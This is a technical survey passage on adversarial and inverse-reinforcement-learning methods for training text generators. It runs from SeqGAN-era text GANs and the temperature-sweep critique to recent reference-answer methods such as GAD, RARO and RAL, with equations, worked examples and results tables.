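The choice of training texts may matter more than the choice of loss. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every answer that a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a verifier. They then trained the original model on those answers by ordinary likelihood, in the same order, without using rewards or removing wrong answers. Its average accuracy across four benchmarks stayed within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the reinforcement learning run's.

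The order of the answers mattered. Training on them in reverse improved the model at first, then undid most of the improvement. On logic puzzles, the starting model was 71.9 points behind the final one, and repeated training on only the last batch of answers cut this gap to 0.9 points. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to come equally close on school maths problems.

Likelihood training can therefore reproduce nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning once the right texts have been found, though finding them took most of the work. This fits the idea that a reward is mainly useful for guiding a search, but Sheng and colleagues used an exact verifier, which is more reliable than a learned reward. Their result may also help explain one in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), where reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter verifier beat fine-tuning on answers from a 120-billion-parameter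 model on every benchmark. The larger model's answers may have been good but too unlike what the smaller generator would write, and fine-tuning on them made the generator worse at maths.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always help, however, even when answers are easy to check. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 synthetic tasks in diagnosing failed AI training runs, with a program that scores every answer. Fine-tuning on 1,200 reference answers nearly solved the benchmark. Training for another 60 steps with GRPO and the verifier added 0.22 points on familiar kinds of task, which could be chance, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. For most of the remaining errors, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, so GRPO had few differences between answers to learn from. Replacing the verifier with a learned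 reward would not have created any.

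## The first alternating schemes for text, 2017 to 2022

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers built the first text generators that were trained in alternation with a learned reward. Most were small recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. They usually generated single sentences, such as photo captions, with no prompt.

### SeqGAN and the problem of discrete words

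In an image GAN, the discriminator's gradient shows how its output would change if a pixel were slightly brighter, and the chain rule uses this to calculate a gradient for the generator's parameters. With text, this calculation fails at the step where the generator picks a word. Suppose the generator gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.4. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "red" if the number is below 0.6. Raising the probability of "red" to 0.601 almost never changes the word, so the discriminator's output stays the same and its slope is zero. When the word does change, the output jumps.

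The discriminator's average output over many samples does change smoothly with the word probabilities, because it equals 0.6·D(red) + 0.4·D(blue). The policy gradient estimates the slope of this average without differentiating the discriminator. SeqGAN, the 2017 system that set the pattern for later work, trained its generator this way. The main alternative gives the discriminator a blend of words instead of a single word. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, note that this makes the gradient less noisy but biased.

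SeqGAN's discriminator could judge only complete sentences, but the generator needs to know which words helped. SeqGAN therefore used rollouts, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set out in *SDA*. After each word, the generator finishes the sentence N times, and the word's reward is the average output of the discriminator:

Q(y₁…yₜ₋₁, yₜ) = (1/N) Σₙ D(completion n).

If four completions of "A man riding a horse" score 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, the reward for "horse" is their average, 0.4. If completions of "A man riding a toaster" average 0.05, the reward for "toaster" is 0.05. The method takes a lot of computation, because with 16 completions for every word except the last, a 20-word sentence needs 304 extra completions.

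### Sparse rewards and mode collapse

A good discriminator soon recognises almost all generated sentences, which then get rewards close to zero and give the generator little to learn from. Che, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that even careful pretraining did not solve this problem. LeakGAN, also from 2017, was designed to help the generator by passing it the discriminator's internal features as it generated text.

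Mode collapse was the other common problem. The discriminator scores sentences one at a time, so until its next update it gives the hundredth copy of a convincing sentence the same score as the first.

MaliGAN, by Che and colleagues, replaced absolute scores with comparisons inside each batch. It weights each sentence by D/(1 − D), divides by the batch total and subtracts a baseline that rises slowly during training. Suppose the discriminator gives four sentences 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, which as raw rewards are all close to zero. Rescaled to average 1, the weights are about 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and subtracting a baseline of 1 leaves −0.5, −0.5, 0 and +1. GRPO later used a similar comparison within a group of answers.

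With the best discriminator, D/(1 − D) equals p/q, where p is a sentence's probability under the distribution of reference texts and q is its probability under the generator. Averaging (p/q)·∇log q over generated sentences gives the same result as averaging ∇log q over reference texts, which is the likelihood gradient. MaliGAN is therefore meant to cover all the reference texts, but it can reweight only sentences that the generator writes. To reach sentences the generator would not write unaided, the full version copied the opening of a real sentence, had the generator finish it several times and compared only those completions with one another. The copied opening became shorter as training went on.

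On sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard language-modelling corpus, likelihood training reached a test perplexity of 138.2 and the full MaliGAN reached 123.8. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose from, so lower is better. It is a fairer test than BLEU here because it rises sharply when a model gives a real sentence a probability near zero. But the networks and datasets were small, and the likelihood-trained model overfitted in a parallel experiment on Chinese poems, so MaliGAN may have helped mainly by preventing overfitting.

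### A reward for every word

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to solve both problems with maximum entropy IRL. Their reward model is a small network that scores each word given the words before it, and the reward of a text is the sum:

R(y) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ).

A generated sentence with one bad word can therefore lose reward only at that word. The generator maximises the average reward plus its own entropy. In the policy gradient, the entropy term adds −log π(aₜ|sₜ) to the reward for each word. This bonus is 0.1 for a word chosen with probability 0.9 and 4.6 for one chosen with probability 0.01, which encourages the generator to keep using less common words.

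Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the generator by likelihood and start the reward model with random parameters.
2. In the reward step, hold the generator fixed. Draw reference texts and generated texts, then raise the reward of the former and lower that of the latter, using importance weights proportional to exp(R)/q.
3. In the generator step, hold the reward model fixed. Draw new texts, estimate the future reward from each word by sampling continuations, and update the generator.
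4. Repeat the reward and generator steps until training converges.

A per-word reward still requires the extra computation of rollouts, because a word's full value depends on what follows it. Shi and colleagues found that training was more stable and worked better when the reward model got far more updates than the generator. They settled on 10 epochs of reward training for each batch of generator training. Likelihood pretraining worked best at 50 epochs for texts of 20 tokens, but at 10 epochs for texts of 40.

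Their first test used artificial data. A recurrent network with random parameters, called the oracle, generated 10,000 sequences for training. The oracle can compute the probability of any sequence, so it can also score the trained generators' output. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of that output under the oracle, where lower means more probable.

| System | Oracle NLL, length 20 | Oracle NLL, length 40 |
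|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 9.038 | 10.411 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 | 10.310 |
| RankGAN (ranks texts instead of classifying them) | 8.247 | 9.958 |
| LeakGAN | 7.038 | 7.197 |
| Shi and colleagues | 6.913 | 7.083 |
| The oracle's own sequences | 5.750 | 4.071 |

For real text, Shi and colleagues trained on 80,000 captions from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, and measured BLEU in two directions. Forward BLEU compares each generated caption with a set of real ones, so it falls when the generator writes phrases that people don't use. Backward BLEU compares each real caption with the generated ones, so it falls when the generator misses phrases that people do use. They also took 20 captions from each source and asked 20 people whether each one was real.

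| Source of captions | Forward BLEU-4 | Backward BLEU-4 | Judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.498 | 0.551 | 20.5% |
| SeqGAN | 0.511 | 0.513 | 45.0% |
| LeakGAN | 0.699 | 0.549 | 54.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.586 | 0.660 | 55.0% |
| Real captions | 0.598 | 0.649 | 72.5% |

LeakGAN scored about 10 points higher than real captions on forward BLEU. Shi and colleagues suggest that it had collapsed onto safe, common patterns, which match something in almost any set of captions. Its much lower backward BLEU score fits this explanation. But their own system scored higher than real captions on backward BLEU, so that measure doesn't test diversity alone. A generator that concentrates on common phrases may cover more of the test captions than an equally large sample of human writing does.

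In the human test, the new system scored almost the same as LeakGAN on captions. On sentences from film reviews, which are longer and more varied, people judged 46.3% of the new system's sentences to be real, compared with 38.5% for LeakGAN and 69.8% for real reviews. With only 20 sentences per system, even this difference between the two systems is uncertain.

### Whether the method avoids mode collapse

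Shi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the extra diversity. They argue that ordinary GAN training partly minimises KL(q ‖ p), the mode-seeking or reverse KL divergence, which gives an infinite penalty to any text with zero probability under p. Their method replaces p with p_R, the distribution implied by the reward. Because p_R is never zero, no text receives an infinite penalty.

This argument is weak because the objective is still a reverse KL divergence, and a probability can be tiny without being zero. Suppose p_R gives two kinds of good sentence a probability of almost 0.5 each and gives a nonsense sentence e⁻²⁰. A generator that writes only one of the good kinds has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. A generator that writes both kinds equally often but writes the nonsense sentence 10% of the time has a divergence of 1.67. The first generator therefore does better on this objective,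 although it never writes the other kind of good sentence.

The entropy bonus helps in principle, because the best generator for reward plus entropy matches p_R and so produces both kinds of sentence. But a small network may not reach that optimum. The generator also learns only from texts it samples. If it stops writing one kind of sentence, the reward step can raise that kind's score without limit and the generator will never receive the reward. Shi and colleagues credit the bonus for their backward BLEU scores but report no run without it.

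### Stories about photographs

AREL, Wang and colleagues' storytelling system, applied a similar loop to generating text from an input, in this case photographs. Its reward model scores each sentence of the story together with the matching photograph. The generator is first trained by maximum likelihood, and training then alternates between the two models every 50 or 100 steps. The generator maximises reward plus entropy, as in Shi and colleagues' method.

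The reward step is simpler because it leaves out the importance weights. Without them, nothing in the objective limits the reward, since doubling every score doubles the gap between human and generated stories. AREL therefore passes the score through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1. When the researchers tried an unbounded function, training oscillated severely.

AREL raised BLEU-4 and METEOR by only 0.4 points each over likelihood training, but people saw a much larger difference. Crowd workers mistook AREL's story for the human one 38.4% of the time, compared with 34.3% for an ordinary GAN and 22.4% for likelihood training. In direct comparisons, they found AREL's story more relevant to the photographs than the likelihood-trained system's in 61.7% of cases and less relevant in 25.1%. Against the GAN, the figures were 52.9% and 35.8%. Most of the improvement over likelihood training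 therefore came from having a learned reward, and less from AREL's particular form of it.

The generated stories were also less varied than the training stories. Men appeared about twice as often as women in the training stories but 3.4 times as often in the generated ones. Parties outnumbered graduations by 6.5 to 1 in the training stories and by 10.7 to 1 in the generated ones. Wang and colleagues don't report these figures for the system trained on likelihood alone, so alternating training may not be the cause.

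### The temperature sweep

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, pointed out that earlier comparisons had put likelihood-trained generators at a disadvantage. Most language models have a temperature setting, α, which controls how random their sampling is. The model raises each word's probability to the power 1/α and rescales the results to sum to one. If three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 turns them into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Lower temperatures give safer but more repetitive text. The GAN studies had sampled from their likelihood-trained baselines at a temperature of 1, while adversarial training had already made their own generators less random.

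Simply lowering the temperature of a likelihood-trained model was enough to beat every GAN on the oracle test with sequences of length 20.

| Generator | Oracle NLL |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Shi and colleagues | 6.91 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At a temperature of 0.4, the model scores better than the oracle's sequences, which averaged 5.75. At 0.001, it produces almost the same sequence every time and scores better still, because the test measures how probable the output is and doesn't measure diversity. Forward BLEU has the same defect, since one good sentence repeated over and over gets a perfect score.

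Caccia and colleagues sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. One model is clearly better only if it offers higher quality at every level of diversity. They built their own version of SeqGAN instead of tuning every published GAN, and added improvements from later papers, including a per-word loss, an entropy bonus and LeakGAN's shared features. They gave it 300 tuning runs, six times as many as they gave likelihood training. Likelihood training still produced higher quality at every level of diversity, on both artificial data and news sentences.

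In a typical comparison, on news text at a temperature of 0.8, a model trained by likelihood scored 0.32 on BLEU-5 against LeakGAN's 0.27. Its texts also overlapped less with one another, as measured by a self-BLEU of 0.41 against LeakGAN's 0.51. In Caccia and colleagues' own GAN, the variety of the output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best versions used very small learning rates and a lot of pretraining, which kept them close to the likelihood-trained model.

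### Training without a likelihood start

Adversarial training might have been contributing almost nothing if GANs did well only by staying close to a model pretrained by maximum likelihood. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tested this with ScratchGAN, which starts from random parameters and learns only from its discriminator. After each word, the discriminator estimates the probability D that the text so far is real, and the generator receives a reward of 2D − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. Very large batches reduce the noise in the policy gradient, and regularisation stops the discriminator from memorising the training texts.

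ScratchGAN trained stably, with no mode collapse in any of 50 runs from different random starts. On a measure of overall similarity in meaning, its texts were slightly closer to real ones than those from likelihood training. But its perplexity on news sentences was 154, compared with 42 for likelihood training and 5,725 for a random model. Although it had learned a good deal of English from a discriminator alone, it assigned very low probabilities to many ordinary sentences. Perplexity favours a model trained to minimise it, but a gap this large probably reflects real omissions as well as grammatical faults.

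De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried training ScratchGAN with five discriminator steps for each generator step, and training failed. Shi and colleagues' advice about update ratios may therefore not apply to every system. Their system differed from ScratchGAN in many ways, including pretraining and the form of the reward.

### Earlier claims after the sweep

The oracle scores and forward BLEU scores no longer count as evidence for SeqGAN, LeakGAN or Shi and colleagues' method, because changing one sampling setting produces the same improvement. BLEU is also a poor measure of quality. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues built a model that predicts each word from only the previous four. It scored 20.67 on BLEU-5, against 20.73 for real news, although its sentences were very poor.

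Shi and colleagues' diversity claim is harder to settle. Caccia and colleagues did not include Shi and colleagues' method in their temperature sweeps, and low temperatures eventually destroy diversity. But slightly lowering the temperature of a likelihood-trained model might also raise backward BLEU, by replacing some of its nonsense with phrases that people use, though none of these studies tested this.

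The sweep also weakened the original motivation for text GANs. Caccia and colleagues argue that if exposure bias were the main cause of poor writing, likelihood training should do worst on longer texts, where more errors can accumulate. It didn't, although the longer texts were news sentences of at most 50 words.

Two findings held up better. ScratchGAN confirmed that frequent, bounded rewards make adversarial training much more stable. AREL's advantage with human judges also still stands, because the criticism is mainly about generating text with no input, where a generator should produce the full variety of the data. AREL's task was to write a story about five photographs, which requires only one good story. AREL also generated its stories by searching for a highly probable text rather than sampling, so if the baseline did the same, temperature cannot explain the difference.

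### Pretrained models and PPO

In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2021) suspected that earlier discriminators had been too weak to guide a generator. They used pretrained language models for both roles, with GPT-2 (117 million parameters) as the generator and RoBERTa (125 million) as the discriminator. The discriminator sees a human text and a generated text for the same prompt and gives each a probability of being the real one, with the two probabilities summing to 1. The generated text's probability is its reward, so a text as convincing as the human one gets 0.5.

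After a short period of likelihood training, each round collects a batch of texts, scores them, and updates the generator and discriminator. PPO's clipping rule limits how much each update can change the generator. At first, 30% of the texts in each batch are human-written and receive a fixed reward of 2, and this share shrinks over time. Rewarding human texts raises their probability, as likelihood training does, so training never relies entirely on the discriminator.

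Wu and colleagues compared the result with GPT-2 fine-tuned by likelihood, using temperature sweeps and a human test with 500 judgements per task.

| Task | TextGAIL preferred | Likelihood preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Photo captions, no prompt | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| News sentences, no prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Sentence using given words | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| Ending for a given story | 60.5% | 23.4% |

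Only the differences on the two prompted tasks are statistically significant. The sweeps show the same pattern except on captions, where TextGAIL also did clearly better. A discriminator can learn more when there is a prompt, because it can check whether the text fits the prompt. When Wu and colleagues replaced the paired discriminator with one that judged a single text, BLEU-2 on the given-words task fell from 16.23 to 13.72.

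SeqGAN diverged even with pretrained models, ending at a perplexity of 140 on the given-words task, compared with 15 for TextGAIL. Removing PPO from TextGAIL also made it diverge, and removing the human texts raised its perplexity to 133.

Without further training, the discriminator picked the sensible story ending over a wrong one in 79.1% of cases on a separate test, where guessing would give 50%. The likelihood-trained GPT-2 scored 69.6%. A discriminator without pretraining scored only 51.2%, so most of this ability came from RoBERTa's pretraining rather than from the alternating loop.

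### Learning the weights of a summary reward

Fu, Xiong and Dong (2022), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization*, kept Shi and colleagues' equations but replaced the neural reward model with four adjustable weights. Each weight applies to a feature chosen by hand:

- ROUGE-L, the overlap with the reference summary;
- novelty, the share of phrases that do not appear in the article;
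- coverage, the share of words that come from the article;
- compression, the length of the summary relative to the article.

The reward is the weighted sum of these features. In the reward step, the gradient for each weight is the feature's average in human summaries minus its importance-weighted average in generated ones. If novelty averages 0.78 in human summaries and 0.14 in generated ones, its weight rises by an amount proportional to 0.64. The weight on ROUGE-L tends to rise whatever the model generates, because a reference summary always matches itself perfectly.

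Each epoch begins with a reward step on 100 human and 100 generated summaries. The generator, the pretrained model BART, then trains with the reward weights held fixed. For each article, it samples one summary and writes another by always choosing the most likely next word, and it is updated using the difference between their rewards. It also receives a small amount of likelihood training to prevent repetition.

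The table shows results for the smaller version of BART on news articles. FactCC is a classifier that estimates how often the article supports the summary.

| | Likelihood | ROUGE as reward | Learned weights | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 39.0 | 41.9 | 42.2 | – |
| Novelty | 14.1 | 26.0 | 58.8 | 78.0 |
| Coverage | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.7 | 84.0 |
| Compression | 15.2 | 16.4 | 13.8 | 13.5 |
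| FactCC | 82.7 | 75.1 | 57.2 | 41.4 |

The learned weights moved every chosen feature towards the human level. Equal weights for all four features gave a ROUGE-L of only 40.7, so learning the weights helped. The fall in FactCC is harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues point out that human summaries score even lower and that copying is an easy way to look accurate. They also found that accuracy fell less for a given gain in novelty than under the other methods. Still, a generator can match people's rate of new phrases by making things up, which none of the four features directly penalises.

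Three judges compared 100 pairs of summaries and preferred the one produced with the learned weights to the one produced with the ROUGE reward 55.7% of the time. Any two judges agreed on only 57% of pairs, barely above chance. They were asked which summary was closer to the human one and did not have to read the article, so their preferences are weak evidence of whether the summaries were accurate.

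## Alternating training of large language models from reference answers

Many writing tasks have plenty of good examples but no verifier or human comparisons. For example, funding agencies publish abstracts of the grants they award, and literary magazines keep archives of poems. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) argues for learning from such examples instead of comparisons. Comparisons are noisy, partly because both answers usually come from the same model. Privacy rules may also stop an organisation from showing medical records to outside annotators.

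*Escaping the Verifier* gives another reason for learning a reward, which did not apply to the small networks of 2017. Today's models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but reference answers rarely include any reasoning. The probability of a reference answer a to a question q is then a sum over every reasoning text z that could come before it:

π(a|q) = Σ_z π(z, a|q).

When a model reasons before answering, the likelihood of a reference answer is a sum over every possible chain of reasoning, which nobody can compute. Ordinary fine-tuning avoids this sum by training the model to answer immediately. If the question is "What is 4,271 × 6,358?" and the reference answer is 27155018, the model has to write the first digit before it has worked anything out. Reinforcement learning scores the final answer and lets the model find its own reasoning. Alternating training and likelihood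 training provably have the same optimum, but likelihood training reaches it only if the developer can compute the likelihood.

### First tests on pretrained models

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried two older IRL methods on Google's T5 and PaLM 2 models, including GAIL, whose discriminator scored every token. When the scores were negative, each extra token lowered the generator's total reward, so it could learn to stop immediately, whereas positive scores often led it to keep writing until it reached the maximum length. The researchers stabilised GAIL on T5 by starting from a likelihood-trained model and, for summaries, adding a likelihood loss, but they found it very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

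The other method, inverse soft Q-learning, has no discriminator. Wulfmeier and colleagues rewrote its loss for each token of a reference text as

−log π(a|s) + λ·(log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·V(s+a))²,

where V is a value computed from the model's logits. The first term is the usual likelihood loss. With γ = 1, the expression in brackets is the reward that the logits imply for the token, so the second term discourages large implied rewards. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary likelihood training. On English-to-German translation, BLEU rose from 32.3 to between 33.7 and 35.7, depending on λ.

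This method can learn from reference texts alone, which saves a lot of time because sampling a batch from the largest T5 model took about 1.8 times as long as a likelihood update. A version that also used the generator's own samples produced more varied solutions to maths problems but was hardly more accurate. Its learned reward had a correlation of 0.64 with ROUGE-1 on summaries but only 0.17 with correctness on maths problems, where a correct answer depends on a single number at the end.

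These results gave little reason to bring back alternating training. The later methods score each answer as a whole, so the generator no longer gains or loses reward simply by writing another token.

### Imitating a stronger model

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses alternating training for distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. Outsiders can read the teacher's answers but not its token probabilities, so the method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), uses 200,000 collected answers as reference texts.

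The discriminator is a copy of the generator with a scalar head. Its loss for each prompt is

−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(generator's answer)),

which is the Bradley–Terry loss with the teacher's answer always in the role of the preferred one. The generator writes eight answers per prompt and trains on their scores with GRPO. Both models first have a warm-up epoch, in which the generator learns from the teacher's answers by supervised fine-tuning and the discriminator learns to tell the two models apart. In the two epochs that follow, each batch updates the generator and then the discriminator.

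The full method beat fine-tuning alone only when the discriminator had a warm-up. GPT-4o scored the answers against its own, with 50 meaning that they were equally good. A 7-billion-parameter generator scored 50.8 with the full method and 49.2 with fine-tuning alone. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the full method scored 49.0, probably because an untrained discriminator gave the generator little useful feedback.

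The table shows results for the largest generator, with 14 billion parameters. The chat prompts resemble those used in training, while Dolly is a separate set of instructions. Lengths are averages in tokens.

| | Score on chat prompts | Length | Score on Dolly | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 50.0 | 322 | 49.1 | 202 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.6 | 319 | 48.2 | 151 |
| GAD | 52.1 | 439 | 50.4 | 263 |
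| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | 329 | 49.8 | 149 |

GAD scored slightly higher than its teacher, but its answers to chat prompts were a third longer. Model judges often favour long answers, so some of the gain may come from length. Human judges also preferred GAD, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every pairing with the original or fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned model shared more short phrases with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD model did, but its answers scored lower, so it had apparently imitated the teacher's wording more closely than the quality of the teacher's answers.

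### RARO: one model in both roles

Distillation needs a stronger model to imitate. *Escaping the Verifier* introduces a method for learning from any collection of expert answers, called relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation (RARO). A single language model acts as both generator and discriminator, with a different prompt for each role. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of questions with their reference answers. The generator writes 16 answers to each question, with reasoning.
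2. Show the discriminator a question, the reference answer and one generated answer without its reasoning. The discriminator reasons about the two answers, then picks one or declares a tie.
3. Give the generator a reward of 1 if the discriminator picked its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. Have the discriminator judge another set of pairs, half from the current batch and half from earlier ones. Give it a reward of 1 for picking the reference answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
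5. Update the model on both roles together, using GRPO.

RARO therefore trains the generator and the discriminator in the same update instead of alternating between them. The developer balances the two by weighting their losses. For maths problems, the discriminator's loss had eight times the weight of the generator's.

The tie option matters most once the generator is good. Suppose all 16 of its answers to a question are as good as the reference. Without ties, the discriminator can only guess, so each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0 at random, and GRPO reinforces about half of the answers and discourages the rest. With ties, the discriminator gets an average reward of 0.5 for guessing and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it should declare a tie whenever its chance of guessing correctly is below 55%. All 16 answers then get a reward of 0.6, so their advantages are zero and GRPO neither reinforces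 nor discourages any of them. In one run, the discriminator settled into declaring a tie about 70% of the time.

The earlier pairs in step 4 come from a replay buffer, a store of past outputs. Without it, the generator cycled through a few ways of fooling the discriminator, reusing each one once the discriminator no longer detected it. The discriminator's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and the discriminator eventually labelled everything a tie, which left the generator with nothing to learn from. The discriminator also labelled everything a tie when it had to judge without reasoning first.

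The researchers removed one component at a time from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepMath, a collection of varied maths problems.

| Version of RARO | Accuracy on DeepMath |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Discriminator sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Discriminator does not reason | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

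Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the differences for separate models and for the tie option could be due to chance. The evidence for the replay buffer and for reasoning is stronger, because removing either one also caused a visible breakdown in training.

### How close RARO came to a verifier

The researchers tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. DeepMath problems have known final answers. For poetry, GPT-5 wrote a prompt to match each of about 40,000 published poems, then judged whether the generator's poem or the original was better.

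One competing method also uses reinforcement learning but needs no discriminator. Its reward for reasoning z is log π(a*|q,z), the log-probability of the reference answer a* given the question q and that reasoning. Another has the model write an explanation for each reference answer, then fine-tunes the model on the explanations and answers. A third runs several rounds of DPO with the reference answer as the preferred one. The table gives the best result from these three methods alongside that of ordinary fine-tuning.

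| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | Best of the other three | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion (wins against the original) | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

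On Countdown, the generator learned to search. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried one combination after another, noting whether each result was too high or too low, and found 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) on the twentieth attempt. No reference answer contained a search like this. The skill depends on having enough tokens to reason. With only 256 tokens, RARO's accuracy was 33.1%, worse than fine-tuning. With 4,096 tokens it reached 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% because it hardly used the extra tokens.

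The DeepMath results are less surprising than they look, because most of the problems have one right answer and the discriminator is given the reference answer next to the generated one. It can learn to label matching answers as ties, which gives a correct generated answer a reward of 0.6. This is much like a verifier comparing an answer with a key. Countdown is a better test, because a correct expression does not have to match the reference.

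RARO was designed for tasks like poetry, and a win rate of 25% is a big improvement on 5.9%. But GPT-5 was the only judge, and it still chose the published poem three times out of four. Rewards oscillated during the poetry runs, although they generally rose. For poetry, the discriminator's reward for a tie was 0.5, no more than it would average by guessing, which may have contributed to the instability.

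The discriminator can also help select answers after training. The researchers had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then ran a knockout tournament in which the discriminator chose the winner of each pair by majority vote. This raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%.

### RAL: a separate discriminator

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, describe a simpler method called reinforced adversarial learning (RAL). The discriminator is a separate language model that can be much larger than the generator. It receives a question and a single answer, with no reasoning or second answer for comparison. It outputs one token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, without reasoning first. The generator's only reward is the probability that the discriminator assigns to A.

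Each training step has two parts:

1. The generator writes 8 or 16 answers to each question, with reasoning. The discriminator scores the answers, and GRPO updates the generator with a KL penalty. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of 0.
2. The discriminator trains as an ordinary classifier on the reference answers and the correctly formatted generated ones. Leaving out badly formatted answers prevents it from seeing stray pieces of reasoning.

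Some earlier adversarial methods used the discriminator's log-odds as the reward. Bou and colleagues chose the probability because it made training more stable. It also leads to the right optimum in theory. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y among the references and q(y) its probability under the generator. The best discriminator outputs p/(p + q), so the generator's average reward is

Σ_y q(y)·p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)).

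This sum is at most one half, and it equals one half only when q and p are the same. In the earlier three-sentence language, the untrained generator's average reward is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.17, or about 0.38, so it can raise its reward by moving closer to the references. This works only if the discriminator is retrained as the generator changes. If the discriminator were frozen, the generator could get an average reward of 0.75 by writing only sentence A.

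RAL also has an update gate, which keeps the discriminator from becoming too strong too quickly. The training program tracks a moving average of the discriminator's accuracy and skips the discriminator's update when the average is above a threshold, which was 75% in most experiments. It skips at most 50 updates in a row, so that the discriminator doesn't fall too far behind the generator.

For their hardest experiment, on grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues added two more safeguards. One was a replay buffer covering the last 500 batches of generated answers, which supplied a third of the discriminator's training examples. The other was a second, slow-moving copy of the discriminator. The first copy trains as usual, and the second, which computes the rewards, moves a small step towards it after each update:

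new reward weights = 0.995 × old reward weights + 0.005 × trained weights.

If the trained weights suddenly changed and then stayed fixed, the reward copy would take about 140 updates to move halfway to the new values. This keeps the generator's target fairly steady even when the discriminator changes abruptly.

### Tests with the verifier withheld

To find out whether RAL learns correctness or only surface features, Bou and colleagues chose three tasks whose answers a program can check, and used the program only for evaluation. The first was multiplying two four-digit numbers. The second, Countdown-Code, was a version of Countdown in which the model writes the expression into a small program. The third was converting SMILES, a text notation for molecules, into chemical formulas. Ethanol, for example, is CCO in SMILES and C₂H₆O as a formula, so the model has to work out the hydrogen atoms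 that SMILES leaves out.

| | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Reinforcement learning with the verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| RAL, smallest discriminator | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, largest discriminator | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

The figures for multiplication and formulas are accuracies. Those for Countdown-Code are average scores, in which a well-formed but wrong program still earns 0.2.

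On multiplication and Countdown-Code, RAL's lead over the verifier is within the margin of error, and Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the verifier runs. The results therefore show that a learned reward can match the verifier on these tasks, but not that it can do so with as little training. This is still a strong result, because the discriminator never received a correctness label. As the generator improved at multiplication, the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, as expected when generated answers become indistinguishable from the references.

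However, these tasks suit the method. A number or formula has almost no style, so once its format is right, an answer can differ from the reference only by being wrong. The discriminator could also memorise some reference answers, since training on multiplication went through the 20,000 problems about 19 times. The generator must still have learned a general method, because the researchers measured its accuracy on new problems. For Countdown-Code, GPT-5.5 wrote the references and a program removed the wrong ones, so preparing the data already involved a verifier.

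Fine-tuning results depend on how much reasoning the task needs. A fine-tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model almost never multiplied correctly, because it had learned to give the product without intermediate steps. A molecule's formula is easier to read directly from its SMILES text, and fine-tuning did better on this task than any form of reinforcement learning.

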